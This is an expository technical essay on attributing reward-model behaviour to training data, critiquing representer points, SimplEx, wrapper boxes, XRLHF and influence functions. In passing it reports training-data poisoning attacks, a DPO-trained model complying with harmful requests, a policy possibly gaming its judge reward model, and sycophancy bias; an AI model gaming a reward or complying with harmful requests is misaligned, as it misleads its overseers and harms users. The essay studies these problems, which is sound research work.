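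With a deep network, representer points did less well even on this task. Garima and colleagues changed 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels to the wrong class to which a trained model gave the highest probability, then trained a 56-layer network on the result. They compared representer points and influence functions with their own method, TracIn, which multiplies the loss gradients of two examples at several training checkpoints and adds up the products. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50 per cent for each of the other two methods. All three used only the last layer, so TracIn's advantage probably comes from the checkpoints. By the end of training, the network matched 99.6 per cent of the recorded labels, including most of the wrong ones, and its remaining errors were a poor guide to which labels had been hard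 to fit.

### The same sum for preference pairs

The theorem carries over to a reward head. The derivation here follows the proof by Yeh and colleagues, who do not cover preference data themselves. Freeze the transformer and fit w to N preference pairs by minimising

(1/N) Σᵢ −log σ(w·Δφᵢ) + (λ/2)|w|²,

where Δφᵢ is the feature difference of pair i. The factor ½ in the penalty only removes a 2 from the result. The derivative of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), so setting the gradient to zero gives

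w = (1/λN) Σᵢ σ(−w·Δφᵢ) Δφᵢ.

For two new responses to one prompt, with feature difference Δφ, the difference in score is

Δr = Σᵢ [σ(−w·Δφᵢ) / λN] × (Δφᵢ·Δφ).

Each training pair contributes an error weight (in square brackets) times a similarity. The error weight depends on σ(−w·Δφᵢ), the probability that the fitted head assigns to the wrong ranking of pair i. This weight is always positive, so the similarity alone determines the sign of the contribution. A pair counts against a response if its annotators preferred the kind of difference that would make the response lose.

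As in training, a pair that the head already ranks correctly by a wide margin gets almost no weight, however similar it is to the new comparison. Suppose pair A has a margin w·Δφᵢ of 6 and a similarity of 10, while pair B has a margin of 0 and a similarity of 1. Leaving out the common factor 1/λN, A contributes 0.0025 × 10 = 0.025 and B contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is twenty times as much. Pairs with wide margins can still matter in large numbers, since a thousand pairs with A's margin have about the same total error weight as five with B's.

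The largest error weights go to pairs that the head ranks wrongly. Some of these have wrong labels, and others record choices that annotators disagree on. The error weight doesn't depend on the new comparison, so the same few pairs may top the list for many responses.

This problem does occur in image classifiers. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022), the training images that representer points selected for two random test images with the same predicted class often overlapped by more than 70 per cent. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* attributes such repetition to the method's tendency to select training examples with a high loss. The survey also describes a variant that computes the weights differently, depends less on the loss and doesn't require a stationary point.

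The repetition also casts doubt on one of Yeh and colleagues' examples. Their animal classifier mistook 12 of 181 test images of antelopes for deer, and the same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12. These four images show an antelope with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and are labelled as the other animal. Yeh and colleagues conclude that such labels train the network to suppress the class "antelope". That is plausible, but a training image in which the network detects an unlabelled antelope has a large negative weight for that class whatever the test image is. The same four images may have been just as inhibitory for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly, in which case they don't explain the 12 errors.

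Ranking a reward model's training pairs by similarity alone would make the lists vary more from response to response, but the similarities would not add up to Δr.

A finished reward model also raises the question of what to fit the new head to. If it is fitted to the original model's preferences instead of the annotators' choices, the error weight becomes

[σ(Δrᵢ) − σ(w·Δφᵢ)] / λN,

where Δrᵢ is the original model's score difference on pair i. As with the image classifier, the annotator's choice drops out, and the weight can now be negative. Fitting to the choices keeps the meaning of the error weight but produces a different head, whose scores may differ from those that need explaining.

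### Why a share is not the effect of removal

Even with frozen features, a pair's contribution to Δr differs from the change in Δr that would result from deleting the pair and refitting the head. For example, a model might have a single feature and two identical training pairs, each with Δφᵢ = 1, and a penalty chosen so that w = 3. For a new comparison with Δφ = 1, the score difference is 3, and each pair contributes 1.5. Deleting one pair and refitting the head with the same total penalty strength, λN, lowers the score difference to 2.47, a drop of 0.53 rather than 1.5.

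The sum overstates the effect because it treats the error weights as constants. When one pair is removed and the head is refit, the head assigns a lower probability to the other pair's label, so that pair's error weight rises and replaces most of what was lost. Influence functions estimate this readjustment with second derivatives, so they take more computation. The formula for w is still useful for finding pairs that have little effect on the head. Deleting a single pair that has almost no error weight leaves the gradient close to zero, so refitting the head would hardly change w.

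This conclusion applies only to the head. The pair may also have helped to train the transformer, and that training may be why φ separates its two responses so clearly. In that case, the pair has a negligible error weight because the network learned from it well enough to give it a wide margin. The sum may therefore be least informative about the pairs that did most to shape the features. Tests on classifiers confirm that an analysis of the last layer can miss the effects of training data. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* reports that some attacks that plant harmful training examples are visible only in a network's first layer, and that Yeh and colleagues themselves later found that relying on the last layer gives worse estimates of influence.

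### SimplEx: a mixture of known examples

Crabbé and colleagues split up the feature vector instead of the weights. The user of their method, SimplEx, chooses a set of reference examples, called the corpus. SimplEx then looks for the mixture of corpus vectors that comes closest to the feature vector φ of the new input:

minimise |φ − Σ_c β_c φ_c|, with every β_c ≥ 0 and Σ_c β_c = 1.

All such mixtures form the convex hull of the corpus, which for three vectors is the triangle between them. A standard gradient method finds the weights β_c, and an optional penalty limits the mixture to K examples. Because the last layer is linear, a mixture's output is the corpus examples' outputs combined with the same weights, and this would hold for reward scores too.

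The distance that remains between φ and the best mixture φ̂ is the residual. It limits the error in the output, which for a reward head would satisfy

|w·φ − w·φ̂| ≤ |w| × |φ − φ̂|.

If the residual is small, the mixture's score is close to the actual score. But a close score doesn't imply a small residual, because any part of the residual perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged. For example, an equal mixture of an example that scores 2 and one that scores 8 exactly matches a new response's score of 5, even if neither example has much in common with that response. Crabbé and colleagues therefore report R² separately for the feature vectors and the outputs. As expected, they found the feature vectors harder to match for most examples.

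SimplEx was tested on the cancer network with a corpus of 100 patients and on the digit network with 1,000 images. R² was close to 1 for both feature vectors and outputs, and it levelled off with five corpus examples. The comparison methods averaged the K nearest corpus examples, either equally or with more weight on closer ones. As K grew, their accuracy rose and then fell, because the average began to include irrelevant examples.

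SimplEx unsurprisingly did better on feature vectors. An average of neighbours is a mixture of corpus examples, so when SimplEx can use the whole corpus, its best mixture is at least as close to φ as any such average. The experiment shows how large the advantage is and how few examples a good mixture needs.

The weights are not always unique, either. Crabbé and colleagues give an example in which the corpus vector φ₃ lies halfway between φ₁ and φ₂. A mixture of 75 per cent φ₁ and 25 per cent φ₂ then equals a mixture of 50 per cent φ₁ and 50 per cent φ₃, so a user could see either explanation, with the same residual. The weights are guaranteed to be unique if no corpus vector is redundant in this way, but such a corpus can have at most one more example than φ has entries, which is 4,097 examples for Skywork's reward model.

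A large residual means that no mixture of corpus examples represents the new input well. Crabbé and colleagues used this to detect unfamiliar patients. They trained a cancer network on American patients, built a corpus from the same population, and ranked 100 American and 100 British patients by their residuals. The British patients, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease, tended to have larger residuals, and SimplEx separated the groups better than the nearest-neighbour methods. In a similar test with images of letters instead of digits, all the methods did about equally well. A large residual is a reason to distrust the prediction only if the corpus represents the training data well, because a poorly chosen corpus can also produce large residuals.

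A small residual also does not mean that the prediction is right. For one British patient whom the network misclassified, the American corpus gave a mixture of very similar patients, all classified correctly. With a British corpus, the network had also misclassified the most important patient in the mixture. Each mixture describes where the patient lies relative to one corpus, and a doctor would draw opposite conclusions from the two about whether to trust the network.

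Crabbé and colleagues don't claim that SimplEx measures the effect of training examples, and the corpus need not contain any. They see this as an advantage, because doctors can choose patients they know. But it also means the weights can't show how φ came to place two patients close together.

### Wrapper boxes: examples as the decision rule

Both methods explain a decision that a linear layer has already made. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) instead replaces that layer with a classifier that bases its decision on training examples. The method fine-tunes a language model as usual, extracts its features and fits one of three simple classifiers to them. Each classifier gives a new text the majority label of a group of training texts. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses the most similar texts, and a decision tree uses those that end up in the same branch. The third, which the paper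 calls L-means, groups the training texts into a few clusters and uses the nearest one.

The explanation is then the decision rule itself, and it is complete if the user sees every example used in the vote. However, it explains the new classifier, whose predictions can differ from the original model's. Su and colleagues measured how the replacement changed accuracy on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements, and on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Changes are in percentage points.

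| Dataset and language model | Original accuracy (%) | Nearest neighbours | Decision tree | L-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, BART | 80.85 | +0.74 | +0.32 | −0.96 |
| ToxiGen, DeBERTa | 82.77 | +0.96 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen, Flan-T5 | 81.38 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| e-SNLI, BART | 90.28 | +0.11 | −0.92 | −2.82 |
| e-SNLI, DeBERTa | 91.75 | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.84 |
| e-SNLI, Flan-T5 | 90.85 | −0.62 | +0.01 | −0.12 |

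Most of the changes are small, but overall accuracy understates the decline on ToxiGen, where harmless statements outnumber toxic ones three to one. With the decision tree, the share of toxic statements that the classifier caught fell by 9.9 points for BART and 11.9 for DeBERTa, although a higher share of the statements it flagged were actually toxic. That trade-off might be unacceptable for a moderation system.

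Complete explanations can also be too long to read. L-means compares a new text with only two or three clusters, but each cluster stands for thousands of training texts that together determined its label. Showing a user only the most typical of these texts makes the explanation shorter but less faithful.

Su and colleagues also looked for sets of training texts whose removal would reverse a decision. With DeBERTa's features and the nearest-neighbour classifier, they found such a set for every test input, with a median size of 211 texts on ToxiGen and 77.5 on e-SNLI. This complete success is unsurprising, because removing enough neighbours with the winning label must eventually let another label win the vote. The sizes are more informative, since they show how many similar texts support a typical decision. L-means also succeeded every time, but needed a median of 6,377 removals on ToxiGen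 and 140,523 on e-SNLI. The decision tree succeeded for only 12 per cent of inputs on ToxiGen and 3 per cent on e-SNLI, because the search covered only the texts in one branch.

After each removal, Su and colleagues refitted only the simple classifier. The language model had learned its features from all the training texts, including the removed ones, and they acknowledge that they did not test how removing those texts would change the features. Wrapper boxes therefore show which examples determined the vote, but like representer points and SimplEx, they do not show how those examples shaped φ.

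A wrapper box for preferences could also rank responses inconsistently. A nearest-neighbour classifier could compare Δφ for two responses with the feature differences of training pairs and take a vote on which response is better. Because each pair gets a separate vote, the classifier might rank response A above B, B above C and C above A, and no single score for each response could reproduce those preferences. A linear head avoids such cycles because every comparison is a difference between two scores.

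## Explaining a bad response by preference pairs close to it in feature space

SimplEx explains an input as a mixture of examples that the user has chosen. A developer whose language model has written a bad answer would rather have a mixture of the preference pairs that caused it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find such pairs, called XRLHF. The method selects pairs whose feature differences are close to the bad response's feature vector, makes the reward model unlearn them, and then trains the language model further. The resulting language models are better, but the argument that the selected pairs caused the bad responses has several gaps, and the experiments don't compare these pairs with any others.

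### From a response to a set of pairs

XRLHF starts with a response from a policy, the language model that RLHF has trained. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, so Liu and colleagues infer that the reward model gave this response a high score. They then ask which training pairs made the score high. They suspect misleading pairs, which either record the wrong choice or are sound for their own prompt but mislead the model on another. For example, a pair about casual trousers can lead the model to recommend leggings for a job interview.

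Reward-model training maximises the log-likelihood L, which rises whenever any one of the margins w·Δφᵢ rises. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that the feature differences of the training pairs have high scores after training. By their argument, a response whose feature vector φ resembles those differences should also have a high score.

One way to look for a resemblance is to find the pairs with the smallest distance |Δφᵢ − φ|. A small distance guarantees a similar score, but even the nearest pair may be far away. The alternative is to write φ as a mixture,

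φ = Σᵢ ωᵢΔφᵢ, with every ωᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ ωᵢ = 1.

As in SimplEx, the score without the constant b is then the same mixture of the pairs' margins, no matter how far away the pairs are. However, many different mixtures may fit.

XRLHF combines the two ideas in three steps:

1. Find the point φ̂ closest to φ in the convex hull of all the training differences. If φ already lies in the hull, φ̂ = φ.
2. Rank the training pairs by their distance from φ̂.
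3. Add pairs to a set, nearest first, and after each addition check whether φ̂ is a mixture of the pairs in the set. Stop as soon as it is.

The final set is the explanation. Ideally it would have the smallest total distance from φ̂ of any set that can produce φ̂, but finding that set is NP-hard. The nearest-first search takes polynomial time but can include pairs the mixture doesn't need. Suppose φ has one entry, φ̂ is 1, and three pairs have differences of 0.7, 0.5 and 2. The search adds them in that order and returns all three, although the first and last are enough. The reward model will then unlearn the pair at 0.5 even if its weight in the mixture is zero.

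Liu and colleagues derive the method for a reward that is linear in given features. They say it also applies to ordinary reward models, with the output of the last transformer layer as φ. The equation for the score does hold for these models, but the claim about causes needs further support because the equation doesn't describe how the preference pairs trained the network.

### Matching one response to differences between two

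The vector φ describes a single response to a prompt, and Δφ describes how two responses to the same prompt differ. Any part of φ that depends only on the prompt therefore cancels in Δφ.

For example, suppose φ has two entries, where the first encodes only the prompt and the second measures length. Every training difference has 0 in the first entry. Let the training pairs be A = (0, −1), B = (0, 0.5) and C = (0, 2), so annotators chose the shorter response in A and the longer one in B and C. The bad response has φ = (5, 1). The closest point in the hull is (0, 1), which XRLHF explains as two thirds of B and one third of C.

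If w = (0.4, 1), the response scores 3 but the mixture scores 1. The two scores agree only if the first weight is 0. The preference pairs don't push that weight toward 0, because it multiplies 0 in every pair and so has no effect on the likelihood. It keeps its starting value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it.

Real reward models' scores depend on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored responses with prompts that belonged to other responses. Swapping one wrong prompt for another changed a fixed response's score about as much as changing the response did. Although not all of this change is a pure prompt effect like the one in the example, it means w probably gives some weight to what the prompt contributes to φ.

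The mismatch can also lead XRLHF to select the wrong pairs. Suppose the model could have given another response to the same prompt, with the vector (5, 1.8). The bad response is shorter than this alternative, and subtracting the alternative's vector from its own gives (0, −0.8). Pair A is now by far the closest, and the best mixture is 87 per cent A and 13 per cent B. XRLHF selected two pairs in which annotators preferred the longer response, but a developer who asks why the model wrote this response instead of the alternative should look first at pair A, in which they preferred the shorter one.

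The repair is to explain a difference by differences. Choose a reference response to the same prompt and look for a mixture

φ(x, bad) − φ(x, reference) ≈ Σᵢ ωᵢΔφᵢ.

The prompt's contribution cancels within each side, and the same weights approximate Δr, the difference in score. A natural reference is the response of the SFT model, the instruction-following model from which reinforcement learning starts. Liu and colleagues already have these responses, because they subtract the score of the SFT model's response to the same prompt when they set the threshold for calling a response bad.

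When both sides are differences, there is also little reason to make the weights add up to 1. In the example, a difference of (0, 3) lies outside the hull, although it points in the same direction as C and w scores it by the same rule.

The paper's job-interview example illustrates the problem. A user asks what to wear to an interview at a relaxed coffee shop, and the bad response suggests soft leggings or high-rise jeans. One pair that XRLHF selects comes from a conversation about comfortable trousers for girls, in which the user asked for something casual. The preferred response suggests leggings and flared trousers, and the rejected one suggests jeans, khakis or workout trousers. The preferred response resembles the bad one, but both responses in the pair are casual, so the annotator's choice can hardly have taught the reward model to prefer casual clothes to formal ones. The other pair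 is about interviews, but neither of its responses recommends dressing casually.

### A version that compares differences

A related method shows that matching differences can find pairs that matter. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, an open language model trained with DPO on 378,341 preference pairs, without a separate reward model. After this training, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit, whereas the SFT model almost never did.

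For 150 prompts of this kind, Xiao and Aranguri took a harmful response from the DPO model and a harmless one from the SFT model. They ran both responses through the SFT model, averaged the layer-20 activations over each response's tokens, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The mean of these differences gave a single direction for the behaviour. They then computed the same kind of difference for every training pair and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between that difference and the behaviour direction.

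They then removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and trained the model again from the SFT checkpoint. The rate of harmful responses fell from 7.63 to 2.86 per cent, while removing 30,000 random pairs lowered it only to 6.67 per cent. In many of the top pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so in this case the annotation did favour harmful responses.

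The ranking did less well when Xiao and Aranguri removed only the top 3,000 pairs. The rate fell to 5.13 per cent, compared with 3.75 per cent when they chose the 3,000 pairs by a gradient-based method and 3.48 per cent when they used a language model's ratings of how toxic the responses were. They studied one behaviour in one family of models and describe the extension to RLHF as untested. Still, their results support the repaired comparison much better than the original one, because they retrained the model with and without the selected pairs.

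### How far the response lies from the hull

XRLHF always finds an exact mixture for φ̂, but that mixture describes the response itself well only if the residual, φ − φ̂, is small. Liu and colleagues don't report the residuals, and there are good reasons to expect them to be large, even without the mismatch between responses and differences.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that a new point in a high-dimensional space almost never lies in the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point is almost certain to lie outside the hull unless the number of points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. The smallest model in the XRLHF experiments, opt-1.3B, has feature vectors with 2,048 entries, so this threshold is about 10^305 points. The 44,800 pairs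 available to its reward model would be enough for about 41 dimensions.

Feature vectors do not fill a ball evenly, and whether a new one lies in the hull of the others depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains them. Balestriero and colleagues therefore also tested the features of a trained image classifier. With ten features picked at random from 512, between 90 and 95 per cent of test images lay in the hull of the training images, depending on the dataset. With thirty features, at most 14 per cent did.

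Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that a classifier's features vary in only a few ways. He compressed the 128 activations in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers to eight numbers, and sometimes to four, without losing accuracy. In the compressed space, most test images did lie in the hull of the training images. This may be the better description of how such networks generalise, but it doesn't help XRLHF, because the score is linear only in the feature vectors. The compression is nonlinear, so a mixture of compressed points doesn't correspond to a mixture of feature vectors.

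The sizes of the explanations are indirect evidence about the residuals. Liu and colleagues generated 500 responses with each model and applied XRLHF to those they classified as bad. The table gives the number of distinct pairs found across all the bad responses. The first count of bad responses, for example, is 29.4 per cent of 500.

| Model and data | Bad responses | Pairs found | Pairs per bad response |
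|---|---|---|---|
| opt-1.3B, dialogue | 147 | 1,073 | 7.3 |
| pythia-2.8B, dialogue | 138 | 957 | 6.9 |
| pythia-2.8B, summaries | 129 | 836 | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | 121 | 847 | 7.0 |

The last column is the average number of pairs in an explanation if no two responses share a pair. If some do, the true average is higher. A point in general position in 2,048 dimensions can need a mixture of 2,049 others, but for opt-1.3B, all 147 responses together use only about half that many pairs. Either the projected points lay on low-dimensional faces of the hull, or the software accepted a mixture that only approximated φ̂.

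One would expect low-dimensional faces if the responses lay far outside the hull. The closest point to a very distant φ tends to be on a corner or a small face, because it depends almost entirely on how far the hull extends in the direction of φ. A short list of pairs can therefore accompany a poor match. The lists might instead be short because the differences occupy a low-dimensional subspace. Publishing |φ − φ̂| and the gap in score for each response would settle the question.

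### What training implies about the selected pairs

Even a perfect mixture would not prove the claim about causes. Liu and colleagues argue that the training pairs have high margins because training maximises L, and L rises with every margin. But all the margins depend on the same w, so raising one can lower another. Suppose four annotators compare the same two responses, and three of them prefer the first. The likelihood is highest when Δr is log 3, or about 1.1. The pair that records the fourth annotator's choice then has a margin of −1.1, and raising it would lower the other three.

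This happens in HH-RLHF, one of the datasets that XRLHF uses. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) averages the margins of ten reward models on every training pair in the dataset. Many of the averages are close to zero, and some are negative. One pair has an average of −5.86 with a standard deviation of only 0.75, so the models consistently ranked its two responses in the opposite order from the annotator.

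Negative margins are awkward for XRLHF because it is meant to find misleading pairs, including mislabelled ones. If the reward model scores a mislabelled pair's chosen response below its rejected one, the pair contributes a negative amount to the mixture's score, so it cannot be the reason for a high score.

A pair's distance from φ̂ is also a poor guide to how much the pair changed the head's weights w in training. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) points out that this change depends on the distance between the pair's two feature vectors as well as on the prediction error, so a pair with similar vectors hardly moves w. XRLHF may still select such a pair first. For example, if φ̂ = (0, 1), a pair with the difference (0.1, 0.3) is closer than one with (0, 2.5), but the second moves w about eight times as far if the prediction errors are equal.

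The inference from the policy to the reward is no safer. RLHF usually maximises the score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. The best policy for this objective has

probability of y ∝ (SFT model's probability of y) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the SFT model gives one response a probability of 95 per cent and another 5 per cent, the reward model scores them 0 and 2, and β is 1. The best policy writes the first response 72 per cent of the time, even though it has the lower score. This is because the SFT model gives it a high probability, not because of any preference pair. Actual policies are also imperfectly optimised, and they sometimes write unlikely responses because they sample.

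A developer could check the premise by testing whether the trained reward model scores the bad response above the SFT model's response to the same prompt. Comparing the score with scores on other prompts would not be enough, because preference training doesn't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt. Liu and colleagues don't report this check for the responses they explain. They selected those responses because a different reward model gave them low scores.

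As with representer points, the derivation treats φ as fixed, although the pairs also helped to train the transformer. If the network learned from a pair to distinguish two similar responses, training will have pushed their vectors apart, so Δφ could be too long to be among the nearest neighbours of φ̂. Xiao and Aranguri avoid this by measuring every activation in the model as it was before preference training. They also tried taking the activations for the new response from the DPO model, which worked less well.

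Like SimplEx, XRLHF's search would work just as well on examples that the model had never seen.

### Unlearning the pairs

Liu and colleagues test the explanations by reducing the influence of the selected pairs, which should improve the responses if those pairs caused the bad ones. They decided against deleting the pairs and repeating RLHF because of the cost, and because a pair that misleads the model on one prompt may help it on others.

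Instead, they continue training the reward model on the selected pairs with the sign of the gradient reversed, which lowers the likelihood of the recorded choices. This differs from removing what the pairs contributed, which is how they describe it. If a pair were removed, nothing would directly train the reward model to favour either of its two responses. Reversed gradients keep pushing the margin down, even below zero, because the objective has no minimum. The outcome depends on the number of steps and can amount to teaching the opposite preference.

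Further training then maximises the policy's score under the new reward model on the prompts that led to bad responses. On the other validation prompts, a penalty on the KL divergence keeps the policy close to the old one.

For dialogue, Liu and colleagues trained opt-1.3B and pythia-2.8B on a version of HH-RLHF with 112,000 training examples. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on 92,900 examples. In both tasks, they used 20 per cent of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40 per cent for the reward model and 40 per cent for reinforcement learning. They ran every experiment with both PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and ReMax, a simpler one.

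They set aside 500 prompts per task for validation and had the trained policy answer them. An existing open reward model scored the answers, and those below a threshold set by human evaluation of 50 answers counted as bad. After unlearning and fine-tuning, the same reward model and GPT-4 each compared the new policy's answers with the old policy's. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the new answer won, first according to the reward model and then according to GPT-4.

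| Model and data | PPO, bad prompts | PPO, all 500 | ReMax, bad prompts | ReMax, all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opt-1.3B, dialogue | 76.5 / 79.1 | 73.4 / 70.8 | 77.4 / 73.2 | 72.1 / 69.2 |
| pythia-2.8B, dialogue | 79.8 / 76.4 | 74.5 / 71.9 | 80.1 / 81.3 | 78.6 / 72.4 |
| pythia-2.8B, summaries | 71.2 / 75.8 | 67.6 / 69.1 | 68.6 / 74.2 | 62.4 / 70.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | 76.6 / 80.4 | 73.0 / 74.1 | 69.1 / 76.4 | 64.3 / 74.9 |

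On the bad prompts, the new policy won between 68.6 and 81.3 per cent of the comparisons. Each figure is based on at most 147 prompts, so the margin of error is about 7 points. Most differences within a column are therefore too small to mean much, but every rate is clearly above 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that the explanations have high fidelity.

The policy also improved on unseen prompts. With GPT-4 as the judge, XRLHF raised the policy's win rate against the SFT model on the test sets by between 4.1 points (PPO with Llama-2-7B, from 68.4 to 72.5 per cent) and 13.3 points (ReMax with pythia-2.8B on dialogue, from 66.8 to 80.1 per cent). With the open reward models as judges, the gains were 6.0 to 12.9 points. These are the most convincing results in the paper, because the test prompts were not used to select bad responses or to fine-tune the policy.

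### Did the choice of pairs matter?

GPT-4's judgments are important because the open reward model both selects the bad responses and later judges whether the new ones are better. A policy could in principle learn to raise that model's scores without improving its answers. The selection did not use GPT-4, whose judgments show equally large improvements, so the better scores probably reflect better answers.

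Selecting responses for their low scores creates another problem, because some of them will have been unlucky draws. A second answer from the same policy would tend to score higher without any training. If scores varied only from one draw to the next, the second answer would beat a response from the lowest 29.4 per cent about 85 per cent of the time. If scores depended only on the prompt, the second answer would win half the time. The win rates on bad prompts fall within this range. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they drew new answers from the old policy before comparing.

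Unlucky draws can't explain the results on all 500 prompts. A second draw from an unchanged policy would win half the comparisons on average, but the new policy won 62.4 to 78.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues note that these rates are lower than on the bad prompts and suggest that the satisfactory answers may have become slightly worse. Their figures suggest that these answers improved. If 29.4 per cent of the prompts have a win rate of 76.5 per cent and the overall rate is 73.4 per cent, the rate on the remaining prompts must be about 72 per cent. The same calculation for every entry in the table gives 60 to 78 per cent, assuming that the share of bad responses was the same for PPO and ReMax.

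So the new policy also gave better answers where the old ones had been satisfactory, even though the KL penalty was pulling it towards the old policy in those cases. This suggests the method is useful for improving language models, but makes it less convincing that it works by correcting the causes of particular bad responses, since that should mostly improve those responses. A general improvement could have come from the extra training.

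The fine-tuning had advantages unrelated to the selected pairs. It concentrated on the prompts where the policy was weak, which were also the prompts in the fidelity test. It also had no KL penalty on those prompts, whereas ordinary RLHF penalises distance from the SFT model on every prompt. When the KL penalty was removed from the other prompts too, the new policy won 82.8 to 92.4 per cent of the comparisons on the bad prompts, but only 32.0 to 50.8 per cent on all 500. The pairs and the unlearning method were the same as before, so the win rate on the bad prompts depends heavily on how freely the policy can adapt to them and can't measure how well the pairs explain the responses.

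Liu and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the policy on the same bad prompts with the original reward model, which would show how much of the improvement requires unlearning. They also do not report having the reward model unlearn the same number of random pairs, simple nearest neighbours, or pairs chosen by influence functions, so there is no evidence that XRLHF's selection does better than one that takes less compute.

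XRLHF's gains need to be compared with those from unlearning random pairs. Its unlearning pushes the reward model in the same direction as swapping the preferred and rejected responses, and swapping them in random pairs can also reduce harm. When Xiao and Aranguri did this with 30,000 random pairs, OLMo 2's rate of harmful responses fell from 7.63 to 4.96 per cent, a larger drop than from deleting 30,000 random pairs. Swapping the pairs that their method had selected lowered the rate to 1.66 per cent, so almost half of that reduction also occurred with random pairs.

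## Influence functions on reward models, and which layers to use

XRLHF selects preference pairs whose feature differences lie close to a response. An influence function instead estimates how the trained model would change if one pair counted slightly more or less in training. It can cover every weight in the network, including those that produce φ, but for a large model the calculation needs several approximations. Many people simplify it further by using only the last layer, and researchers disagree about how much that loses.

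### From one training example to a change in score

Let θ stand for all the trained weights and Lᵢ for the loss on example i. Training minimises the average loss over N examples. If we add ε times Lᵢ to that average, the minimum moves slightly, and the gradient at the new minimum is again zero:

(1/N) Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ) + ε∇Lᵢ(θ) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the rate at which the weights move:

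dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇Lᵢ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. By the chain rule, any output f of the model then changes at the rate

influence of i on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ.

The gradient ∇Lᵢ describes how the example's loss changes with the weights, and H⁻¹ accounts for how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the weights move. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that removing an example corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in f is the influence divided by −N.

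For a preference pair, Lᵢ = −log σ(Δrᵢ), whose gradient is −σ(−Δrᵢ)∇Δrᵢ. The pair's influence on the score difference Δr between two new responses is

σ(−Δrᵢ) × ∇Δrᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Δrᵢ.

The first factor is the error weight from the representer formula. The second compares the gradients of the two score differences instead of their feature vectors.

The Hessian makes a large difference even in a tiny model. In the earlier example of two identical pairs and a single feature, each pair's representer share of the score was 1.5, but deleting one pair and refitting lowered the score by only 0.53. The influence function predicts a drop of 0.39, which is much closer but still wrong because deleting half the dataset is not a small change.

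The derivation assumes that training has reached a strict minimum. Training of large networks usually stops short of one, so H may have negative curvature in some directions or no inverse. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual remedy, which replaces H with the Gauss-Newton matrix plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix. The Gauss-Newton matrix approximates H but never has negative curvature, and the added term, called damping, guarantees an inverse.

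### Making the calculation affordable

H has a row and a column for every trained weight. For a reward head with 4,096 weights, H has about 17 million entries, and an ordinary computer can invert it exactly. For the whole network, which has billions of weights, H would be too large to store.

Training fewer weights shrinks the problem. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this by freezing the original weight matrices and training a small correction to each. An 8-billion-parameter model might then have 42 million trained weights, but H would still take up about 7,000 terabytes.

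Other methods avoid writing H out. Conjugate gradient and LiSSA solve for H⁻¹∇f step by step, using only products of H with a vector. Each product takes little more computation than an ordinary gradient, but LiSSA can need thousands of steps. EK-FAC approximates each layer's part of the matrix by combining two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and one describing the gradients at its outputs.

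DataInf, the method behind two of the reward-model studies below, takes a more drastic shortcut. It replaces each example's curvature with the product of its gradient vᵢ and itself, adds damping, and then averages the inverses instead of inverting the average:

H⁻¹ ≈ (1/Nλ) Σᵢ [I − vᵢvᵢᵀ / (λ + |vᵢ|²)].

The calculation now needs only dot products between gradients. But an average of inverses can be far from the inverse of an average. For two examples with curvatures of 1 and 9, the average of the inverses is 0.56, while the inverse of the average is 0.2.

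Using gradients in place of curvature also distorts the results for preference pairs. For the reward head, a pair's true curvature is σ(Δrᵢ)σ(−Δrᵢ) ΔφᵢΔφᵢᵀ, but the outer product of its gradient with itself is σ(−Δrᵢ)² ΔφᵢΔφᵢᵀ. This substitute is nine times too large when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 10 per cent, and nine times too small when the probability is 90 per cent.

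### Finding biased labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied DataInf to reward models built on Llama-3-8B and trained with LoRA. They reduced each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000 by shuffling its entries, randomly flipping their signs and summing them in equal-sized groups, which approximately preserves dot products. For 100,000 pairs, compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours and computing the influences took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for plain DataInf. The compressed version detected biased labels about as well as plain DataInf.

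They measured each training pair's influence on the loss over a validation set built to expose a particular bias. To find annotators' bias towards long answers, they used 2,629 pairs from HH-RLHF in which the preferred response was the shorter one. For sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which the preferred response was the less sycophantic one, according to ratings by GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro. A training pair with a positive influence raises the validation loss and is therefore suspect.

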